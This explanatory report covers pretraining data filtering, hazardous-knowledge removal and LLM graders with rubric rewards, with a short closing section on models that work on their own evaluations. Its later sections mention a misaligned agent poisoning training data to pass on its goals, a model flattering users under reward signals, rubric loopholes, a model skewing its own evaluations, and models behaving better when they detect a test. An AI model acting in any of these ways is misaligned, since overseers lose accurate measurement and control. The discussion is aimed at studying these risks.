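Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes 4.1 trillion tokens, about three quarters of what the looser filter keeps, all from pages that score exactly 2. Under the prompt, a page gets its second point for touching on educational subjects, even superficially, and its third for coherently introducing ideas from the school curriculum. A hotel's website with a paragraph on the history of the nearby castle might get a 2, and a page explaining how castles withstood sieges might get a 3. Penedo and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 3 as the best compromise between performance on tests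 of knowledge and reasoning and on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

The small model imitates Llama imperfectly. On the 50,000 rated pages that the team held back from training, its decisions had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If precision and recall were both 82%, Llama would have rejected nearly one in five of the pages that the small model kept. The team treated Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so F1 measures only how well the small model agrees with Llama, not whether a teacher would agree with Llama.

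The South Korean developer Upstage trained a similar classifier on pages that people had annotated, according to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Upstage's software applies the threshold while loading data into the training run, so engineers could tighten the filter between phases, from the top 50% of pages to the top 35%, without building a new dataset.

### The ablations of 2024

Penedo and colleagues tested each design choice by training models with 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data. Scores vary by chance, so for each version of the data they trained two models, each with a different random sample and different starting weights, and averaged the results. Tests of filters used 28 billion tokens and confirmation runs used 350 billion. In all, they trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 GPU hours.

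Training a model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 33% to 37% (guessing would give 25%). Its score on ARC, a test of school science, rose from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best open dataset needed 300 billion for a similar score.

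The ablations also led the team to remove duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot separately. The team had first removed them across all 96 snapshots at once, which had seemed the obvious choice, working backwards from the newest, but the models barely improved. They then tested a 2013 snapshot, of which this method had kept about 10%. A model trained on the text it had removed was better than one trained on the text it had kept. Pages that people keep online for years reappear in later snapshots, so the method had deleted them from the 2013 one and left behind more advertisements and lists of keywords.

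*DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a contest in which the training recipe was fixed and competitors could change only the data. After 416 baseline experiments, its organisers released their own dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% scored by Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing power to train.

FineWeb-Edu and the DataComp-LM dataset both did well in ablations, but they contain quite different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the two datasets' classifiers on one snapshot and found that only 368 websites appeared in both lists of the top 1,000. In ablations for *SmolLM2* (2025), a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style questions, while one trained on the DataComp-LM data did better on everyday common sense. The SmolLM2 team tried several ratios and settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM. An ablation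 can show which filter gives higher scores on a set of tests, but people still have to choose the tests.

### Choosing the mixture

A developer must also decide how much of the training text should be web pages, code, mathematics or academic papers. The Olmo 3 team left most of this decision to software, using a procedure that *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

The software first trains a swarm of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different random mixture. The team used about five models for each source or topic, so 24 web topics needed about 120. It tests every model on a set of tasks, then fits a formula for each task that predicts the error from the mixture. Finally, it searches for the mixture with the lowest average predicted error:

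$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat{f}_i(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j T \le r\, n_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the mixture, $\hat{f}_i$ is the predicted error on task $i$, and $m$ is the number of tasks. $T$ is the length of the run in tokens, $n_j$ is the amount of text available from source $j$, and $r$ is the maximum number of times the same text may appear in the run, which the team set at roughly 4 to 7. The constraint keeps the software from repeating a small source too many times. Olmo 3 had 34 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics and a budget of 6 trillion, so at seven copies these pages could make up at most 4% of the mixture. They ended up at 2.6%, or about four and a half copies. The mixture included less than one full copy of Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

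The team tested the web mixture on models with 1 billion parameters, where it gave a lower average error than the topics' natural proportions. Scores got slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The proxy models were about a thousandth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model, so the procedure relies on the best mixture changing little with scale.

The team controlled the mixture mainly through the tests. When it gave more weight to question answering, mathematics or programming, the software produced mixtures that favoured those skills. The team also set some shares directly, for example fixing code at 25% and web text at 75% while the software chose among programming languages.

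### Newer filters and larger runs

Some ablations published in 2026 led developers to drop a filter. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) tested an extra filter that kept 43% of 1.2 billion image records. The resulting model generated worse images overall, and its score for rendering text inside images fell from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers left the filter out.

In other cases the benefit was mixed or hard to attribute:

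- *CuraWeb* (2026) compared a full pipeline that included classifiers with one that used only rules. The models scored about the same, but the full pipeline kept twice as much text.
- *ZGCM-1* (2026) filtered examples for post-training rather than web pages. The strictest filter gave a better average over six tests than a looser one (68.8 versus 68.0) but a lower score in mathematics (75.4 versus 77.6).
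- *TBDFiltering* (2026) found that its filter clearly beat random selection. It called its lead over FineWeb-Edu's method inconclusive, because different language models had supplied the ratings for the two filters.

All of these comparisons used models far smaller than a frontier model, and the main drawback of a strict filter, running out of text, may not show up in a small experiment. An ablation that draws 28 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion never needs to repeat a page. To fill a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens from FineWeb-Edu alone, a developer would need more than eleven passes through the dataset, and Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that repeating text more than a handful of times adds little. With a looser threshold of 2, fewer than three passes would be enough. The best threshold therefore depends on the length of the run, and a short experiment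 will tend to favour one that is too strict for a long run.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives another reason to doubt very strict filters. It compares the DataComp-LM pipeline, which keeps 2.1% of its original text, with looser versions that keep 13% to about 50%. The experiments suggest pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to text the usual filters discard. If models can learn something useful from such text, a developer with plenty of computing power may lose more by discarding it than by keeping it.

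A better-designed ablation can deal with part of the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing quality classifiers by training a ladder of models of increasing size, with text repeated as often as it would be in the final run. A ladder shows whether a classifier's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. The developers had also compared the classifiers using three tests of how well each one judged documents. These tests took less compute and ranked the classifiers in the same order as the trained models did.

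The tests are also limited. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on academic benchmarks and did no post-training. A model trained on data filtered for school material has an obvious advantage on exam questions, and their FineWeb-Edu model was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting text from Reddit and other broad web sources. The Olmo 3 team reduced this risk by keeping four benchmarks out of its development decisions. For a later training stage, it also checked how well models trained on candidate mixtures performed after post-training.

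Small ablations are good evidence for choosing between two filters, especially when the same filter does better at several model sizes, but they are weak evidence for an exact threshold in a frontier run. The amount of text, how often it is repeated and how the model is used all differ between the experiment and the frontier run. As with learning rates, only a second full-size run could settle whether the threshold was right.

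### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers also filter data to keep a model from learning certain things. An ablation of a safety filter has to measure how much dangerous knowledge the filter keeps out of the model and how much harmless knowledge it keeps out as well.

The approach appeals most to developers of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove safeguards added after its initial training. Researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

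Their pipeline had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, producing a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. Software searched every training document for these terms and approved the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

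The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the pretraining data. In the second, shorter phase of training, they tried both methods. The blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 5.0%, so the classifier classified almost half of the documents that the blocklist caught as harmless.

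The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information given in its prompt or found with a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with a search tool.

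Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, got the best F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model they trained on labelled examples got 0.94.

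Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so Chen, Tucker and colleagues used the small model for that and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter failed, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest it failed because real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents. Beam's tests of the classifiers alone had predicted which one would work best in training, but Anthropic's did not, so a developer can't safely replace the ablation with such tests.

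The small model on its own worked better. With a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The other two thirds remained. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The model had little knowledge of weapons before filtering, and a frontier model would have far more to remove.

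A filter can also remove individual tokens and keep the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines how label errors affect this method. Its best classifier mislabelled 11% of tokens, and the researchers flipped some labels at random to simulate a worse one. Flipping a share $r$ of the labels from a classifier with accuracy $a$ gives an error rate of $1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$, so flipping 10% raises the rate from 11% to about 19%. Filtering became substantially less effective as errors increased. However, token-level classifiers, unlike document-level ones, learned well even from poor labels.

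In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported a removal of this kind on a frontier-scale model. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company found that the model was becoming much better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. The company said it did not want an open release to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

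Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the rest of the additional training added far more hacking skill than the removal took away. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. General programming skill may also be enough for much of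 this work, which would limit the effect of removing security texts.

Maier calls this a rare comparison with and without the data, but points out that outsiders can't check it. They can test the released weights, but to measure the effect of the removal they would also need the unfiltered version and Moonshot's test. NIST, the US standards agency, measured Kimi K3 at 32% on a different exploit test, so that score is little help in checking Moonshot's 33.3%. Maier doesn't explain how Moonshot identified the material, so the result is evidence about the effect of removing data but not about how well an automated filter finds it.

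Developers of closed models have disclosed less about their filters. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that such companies "don't really tell you anything" about pretraining. The magazine also quotes OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weight model, which says the company filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. To judge the filter, outsiders would also need its recall, its false positive rate and a comparison with an unfiltered model.

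### Whose text the filters remove

Ablations measure a filter's effect on test scores, so they can miss harm to people whose writing the tests don't cover. Researchers have found such harm by examining the datasets directly.

In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a dataset Google had built from Common Crawl. One of its rules discarded any page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. The rule removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White American English. Pages mentioning gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, and many of the discarded pages were not obscene. Developers were still testing such lists in 2026. *FLUX* (2026) included one in its intermediate pipelines but left it out of the final design.

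A learned classifier can have a similar bias without a list. In a 2022 paper, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues replicated the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on American high-school newspapers. They reported that it gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary prizes.

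Penedo and colleagues checked their own dataset for skew and found that FineWeb-Edu contains relatively more about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. The model they trained on it was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English. This skew follows from selecting for school material, but a developer who looked only at the gains on MMLU and ARC would not notice it.

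The most serious failure involved LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion captioned web images, parts of which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Its creators had used automated classifiers to tag unsafe images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, which he had found partly by comparing the images with databases of known abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 released a cleaned version, which the MOSS-Image team used in its filtering experiment. The withdrawal did not change models already trained on the original dataset.

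A later study shows how strongly filters shape a dataset. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a small model, trained to tell whether a passage came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb, was right 73% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All three datasets consist of English web text from Common Crawl, so much of the difference must come from how their makers extracted and filtered the pages.

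### What people still inspect

People look at small samples, mostly while designing a filter. For Olmo 3's academic documents, annotators worked out which kinds of document people intend to make public. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the conference paper belongs in training data. Language models then applied the resulting rules to about 156 million documents and removed 4.9% of them. One model checked the first page for sensitive details and another read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document, so both could miss private details that appeared later.

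Anthropic researchers read samples of the documents that the weapons filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This checked the filter's precision but not its recall.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares each new classifier with an older one and examines the 20 documents that rose most in the ranking and the 20 that fell most. This is an efficient way to find out which traits a classifier scores highly, such as good grammar or fewer symbols, but it can miss a bias that moves millions of pages slightly.

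In most of the pipelines described here, people still write the prompt, set the threshold and pick the tests. Pistillo and colleagues judge frontier companies to be close to handing all execution work, including data filtering, to AI agents. If agents also design the filters, they will influence what the next model learns. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, could poison the data to pass its goals on to its successor.

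For Olmo 3, outsiders can see what the quality filter left out and try a different one, because the Allen Institute released its full pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens as well as the 6 trillion it trained on. The pool does not include the roughly 243 billion web documents that the earlier rules and deduplication removed. To examine those, outsiders would have to rerun the pipeline on Common Crawl.

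## Agreement studies: models that grade answers and supply training rewards

The team that built FineWeb-Edu treated a language model's ratings of web pages as correct and tested the filtered data by training models on it. Developers usually justify model graders more directly, by having people and the grader judge the same answers and measuring how often they agree.

### From a prompt to a score

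A model grader receives a prompt containing the user's request, the answer, and instructions on what makes an answer good. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, and ordinary software converts the verdict into a number. The grader may give a single rating, such as a score from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, so nobody has to define what each score means. With a rubric, the grader decides whether the answer meets each of several separate criteria.

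Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Each criterion is worth −10 to 10 points, with negative points for content an answer should avoid. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench in *Does the Citation Matter?* to assess the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. They followed OpenAI's procedure, in which GPT-4.1 judges each criterion in a separate request. Software then adds up the points for the criteria the answer meets and divides by the highest possible total. In the example below, the first criterion comes from HealthBench and the other three are invented.

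| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that call for a doctor | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends taking leftover antibiotics | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 7 + 3 − 8 = 2 of 15 possible points, or 13%. Without the dangerous advice it would have earned 67%.

The rule for combining the verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026), which describes a way to generate rubrics automatically, gives every criterion equal weight:

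$$\text{score} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria, and each $v$ is 1 if the answer passes that criterion and 0 if it fails. With the last criterion reworded as "does not recommend leftover antibiotics", the answer in the table passes two criteria out of four and scores 50%. The dangerous advice now lowers its score by 25 percentage points instead of 53. The formula in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) includes a weight for each criterion, so people can make some failures count for more.

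Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the summed rubric score with a statistical model from educational testing. It estimates an answer's overall quality from which criteria the answer passes and fails, so passing a criterion that nearly every answer passes counts for little. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four sets of rubrics than one trained with a standard method. The approach assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that covers both plain language and patient safety.

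### Scoring a test and steering training

When a grader scores an evaluation, its errors distort a number that people can later correct. Agnoli and colleagues did this with HallOumi, a classifier that checks whether a cited web page supports a statement. HallOumi judged that 47.1% of the cited statements in Google's summaries had support. Two people then checked 100 statements by hand. The classifier had recognised 76.1% of the statements they considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported, so it was too strict. A standard formula adjusts for both error rates:

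$$\frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.57$$

The corrected estimate is about 57%. It is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%, because the hand-checked sample was small.

An error in a training reward is much harder to undo than an error in a test score. Reinforcement learning often compares several answers to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the grader overrates an irrelevant feature that appears in 2% of answers. On a test, this would raise the average score slightly, but in training, answers with the feature keep outscoring the others, so the model produces more of them and the grader makes the same mistake more often. Eventually most answers may have the feature, and correcting the scores would no longer help because the error has already changed how the model answers. Rewards based on people's reactions carry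 the same risk. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after new reward signals had helped make the model flatter its users.

*CARE* (2026) distinguishes two causes of such failures in training with rubrics. A criterion may contain a loophole and need rewriting, or the rubric may not cover an unwanted behavior that emerges during training and need a new criterion. Both repairs have to be made while training continues, and a person or an automated system has to detect the problem first.

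A test that uses the same grader as the training may not reveal the grader's errors. *Rubricon* (2026), another system for generating rubrics, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 HealthBench requests and tested it on 500 others. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded the answers in both training and testing. The test used rubrics written by experts, so a flaw in the generated rubrics could still show up as a low score. But if Gemini misreads a certain kind of sentence, the misreading would raise both the training reward and the test score.

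Developers accept these risks largely because of the volume of work. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards for training a 4-billion-parameter model on instructions with about seven criteria each. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. The published settings imply that Gemini graded roughly 13,000 answers and gave 95,000 verdicts, and the grading cost about $12. By comparison, experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) needed more than an hour on average to compare two pieces of professional work.

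### From written principles to rubric rewards

Before 2022, developers who wanted to train a model on human preferences had people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those people's choices and then scored millions of new answers. The scoring was already automated, but it was based on human judgements of particular cases.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced human comparisons of harmfulness with a model's. The model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a list of written principles, and was then trained on the rewrites. Next, it chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these choices were used to train the reward model. People wrote the principles and still supplied the comparisons of helpfulness.

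OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, used more detailed written policies. A grader with access to the relevant safety policy first chose which generated examples the model should learn from, and later scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. In this second stage, OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the grader to avoid training the model to write deceptive reasoning.

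A general policy can define an unacceptable answer, but it takes a rubric for the individual request to list what a good answer about wound care or a tax return should contain. These rubrics extend automated rewards to tasks without a single checkable answer, and developers were using them to train large models by 2025. Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 compare its own answers against a mixture of rubrics, and kept adjusting K2's judgement with results from tasks where software could check the answer. In RubricArmor and Rubricon, models also write the rubrics, so people no longer set the standard for each request.

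Human feedback is still part of training. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback among its training methods and reports that paid workers still choose between answers, but it doesn't give the contribution of each source. Pistillo and colleagues cite deliberative alignment as part of their evidence that companies have nearly handed this work over to models.

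### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can look high when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a grader each judge 200 answers, each passes 80% of them, and they agree on 85%:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Person fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
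| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Two raters who each passed 80% of answers at random would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds this chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.53$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In the example, the grader passed 15 of the 40 answers that the person failed, so its recall for bad answers was only 62.5%. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with the person 80% of the time and had a kappa of 0. If both raters had passed half of the answers, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

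The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be larger in practice. Agnoli and colleagues also used a rule-based program to check health websites for signs of credibility. One sign was whether a page presents itself as supporting a doctor's care rather than replacing it. The program agreed with people on 86% of 29 judgements about this sign, but kappa was only 0.26 because most pages had it.

Agreement also depends on the form of the verdict. *RECITE* (2026) tests whether AI systems can revise eligibility criteria, such as those for joining a clinical trial, to fit new evidence. Ten experts checked its GPT-4o grader. When revisions were scored from 0 to 4, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.69. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, so a 3 against a 4 hardly matters. When the task was to accept or reject, kappa fell to 0.29. The same grader could be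 adequate for ranking systems but poor at deciding which individual revisions are acceptable.

*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, uses several statistics to assess graders because a grader that marks every paper two grades too low would rank the papers perfectly and still fail students who should pass. Its main criterion is whether the grader could stand in for one of the human reviewers, so it compares the grader with a single reviewer as well as with the panel's average.

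### Graders beside human raters

The study that did most to establish the practice was MT-Bench, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot answers, and its choices matched those of human experts about as often as the experts' choices matched one another's. Later studies repeated the comparison on specialised work:

- HealthBench compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated this check on 3,000 graded answers and got nearly the same result as OpenAI.
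- GDPval compared an automated grader, based on GPT-5, with professionals from the occupations that its tasks came from.
- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a grader on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.
- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared graders with five experts on three kinds of judgement, including whether a submission was valid.
- *DeepSurvey* (2026), on AI-written literature surveys, replaced one member of a human panel with a model and measured how much the panel's agreement changed.

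The table uses several measures, so the useful comparison is between figures in the same row. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters.

| Study | Measure | Grader with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, excluding ties | Raw agreement | 85% | 81% |
| HealthBench, as repeated by Agnoli and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
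| GDPval, from Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement, with half credit when only one rater calls a tie | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Kappa | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | Kappa | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *RECITE*, scale of 0 to 4 | Weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.82 |
| *DeepSurvey* | Fleiss' kappa | 0.640, with the model on the panel | 0.658 |

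In most of these studies, the grader does about as well as another human rater would. That can be a low standard, because where physicians often disagree, a grader can match them and still be wrong by any one physician's standard. Different physicians also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many answers, but a single grader may make the same mistake every time. Reinforcement learning amplifies such repeated mistakes.

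The choice of human standard can also change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which agreement between graders and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one of them, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is an easier standard because, when experts are split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them.

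The HealthBench check covered 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Agnoli and colleagues then used the grader on 41,180 criteria, about 85% of which were specific to one conversation. A grader that recognises whether an answer recommends emergency care may be less reliable at judging whether the answer gives the right dose of a particular drug.

GDPval's agreement figures make OpenAI's grader look closer to human experts than it is. Each verdict scores 1 if the rater prefers the model's work, 0 if the rater prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement falls as the gap between two raters' scores grows. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore reach at least 50%. Measured from 50%, OpenAI's grader achieved about three quarters of the agreement that human experts achieved with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because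 the grader couldn't handle them reliably. They recommend expert comparison as the main method and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers, and the published counts give a kappa of 0.74. In almost all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that people had accepted. This happened for 10.8% of all answers, while the reverse happened for 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72% by human judgement and 62% by the grader's. Some of the rejected answers were correct but left out detail, so the grader would put a model that writes briefly at a disadvantage when comparing it with one that explains everything.

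Averages over a whole rubric can hide weak criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as graders of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for whether the reply failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 for whether it embellished the user's beliefs. On these results, a developer could reasonably automate the judgement about referral and keep people grading embellishment.

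### Errors that graders repeat

Graders tend to favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text follows a formatting rule, so the correct verdict was known. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the answer themselves. Such a grader, if it wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures, would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own. On HealthBench, where the criteria require judgement, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GDPval's grader showed a related weakness, agreeing less with human experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models.

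Answer length is another problem, and the cause may lie in the rubric rather than the grader. A long answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, even when most readers would prefer a shorter one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) now adjusts for this. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity and estimated how much length alone raised their scores. On HealthBench, it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

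| Model | Average length, in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

After the adjustment for length, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last. The adjustment treats extra length as worthless on average, which may be unfair to long answers that include useful warnings. Rubrics don't always favour longer answers. In the Autorubric training experiment, where the criteria came from users' instructions, the average answer became 33% shorter.

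The order of the answers can also sway pairwise graders. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Developers can run each comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but this doubles the number of comparisons. A grader that applies a rubric to one answer at a time avoids the problem.

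Errors are harder to detect when the grader shares them with the model it grades. If both learned the same medical myth from the web, the model will repeat it and the grader will mark it correct. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

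Shared errors limit the value of using several graders. If three graders were each wrong on 10% of answers, their majority vote would be wrong on 2.8% if their errors were independent, but on 10% if they all made the same errors. In the psychosis study, the majority vote did no better than the best single grader, which had a kappa of 0.75. Pombal and colleagues found that combining graders reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

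Better instructions don't always fix a grader's mistakes. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 checks whether a grader can tell from the model's written reasoning which evidence the model used. The grader's prompt includes the correct answer. Staff read the cases the grader had got wrong and found that it treated the correct answer as the model's final choice even where the model had considered and apparently rejected it. OpenAI rewrote the prompt so that the grader would first identify which answer the model had chosen, but this brought only a limited improvement.

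### Models that work on their own evaluations

Besides grading, an evaluation requires people or models to write the test software, fix it and interpret the results. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the measurement of its abilities, and warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

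Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be insignificant for two reasons. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and its assessment found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular because the model helped maintain the tests, but the assessment also drew on outside testers, trial use inside the company and studies of the model's internal workings. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford listed the extent of Claude's role in evaluating Claude among his main concerns about the release.

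A model that repairs test software can change which tasks run, how long each attempt may take and which failures count as technical errors. These changes could make the final score wrong even if the grader agreed perfectly with human experts, so an agreement study would not detect them. Checking this work requires someone to review the code or rerun the tests with software that the model didn't touch.

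OpenAI describes narrower roles in its account of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and mostly gives them to other models. Before the release, OpenAI tested how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company by replaying recent internal sessions up to a certain point and letting the new model continue. A simulator supplied the responses from outside tools so that the test would not touch live systems. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.4 Thinking a real session and a simulated one and asked it to identify the real one. It picked correctly 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 could barely distinguish the simulation from real sessions, but GPT-5.5 might notice differences that the older model missed, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave better in it.

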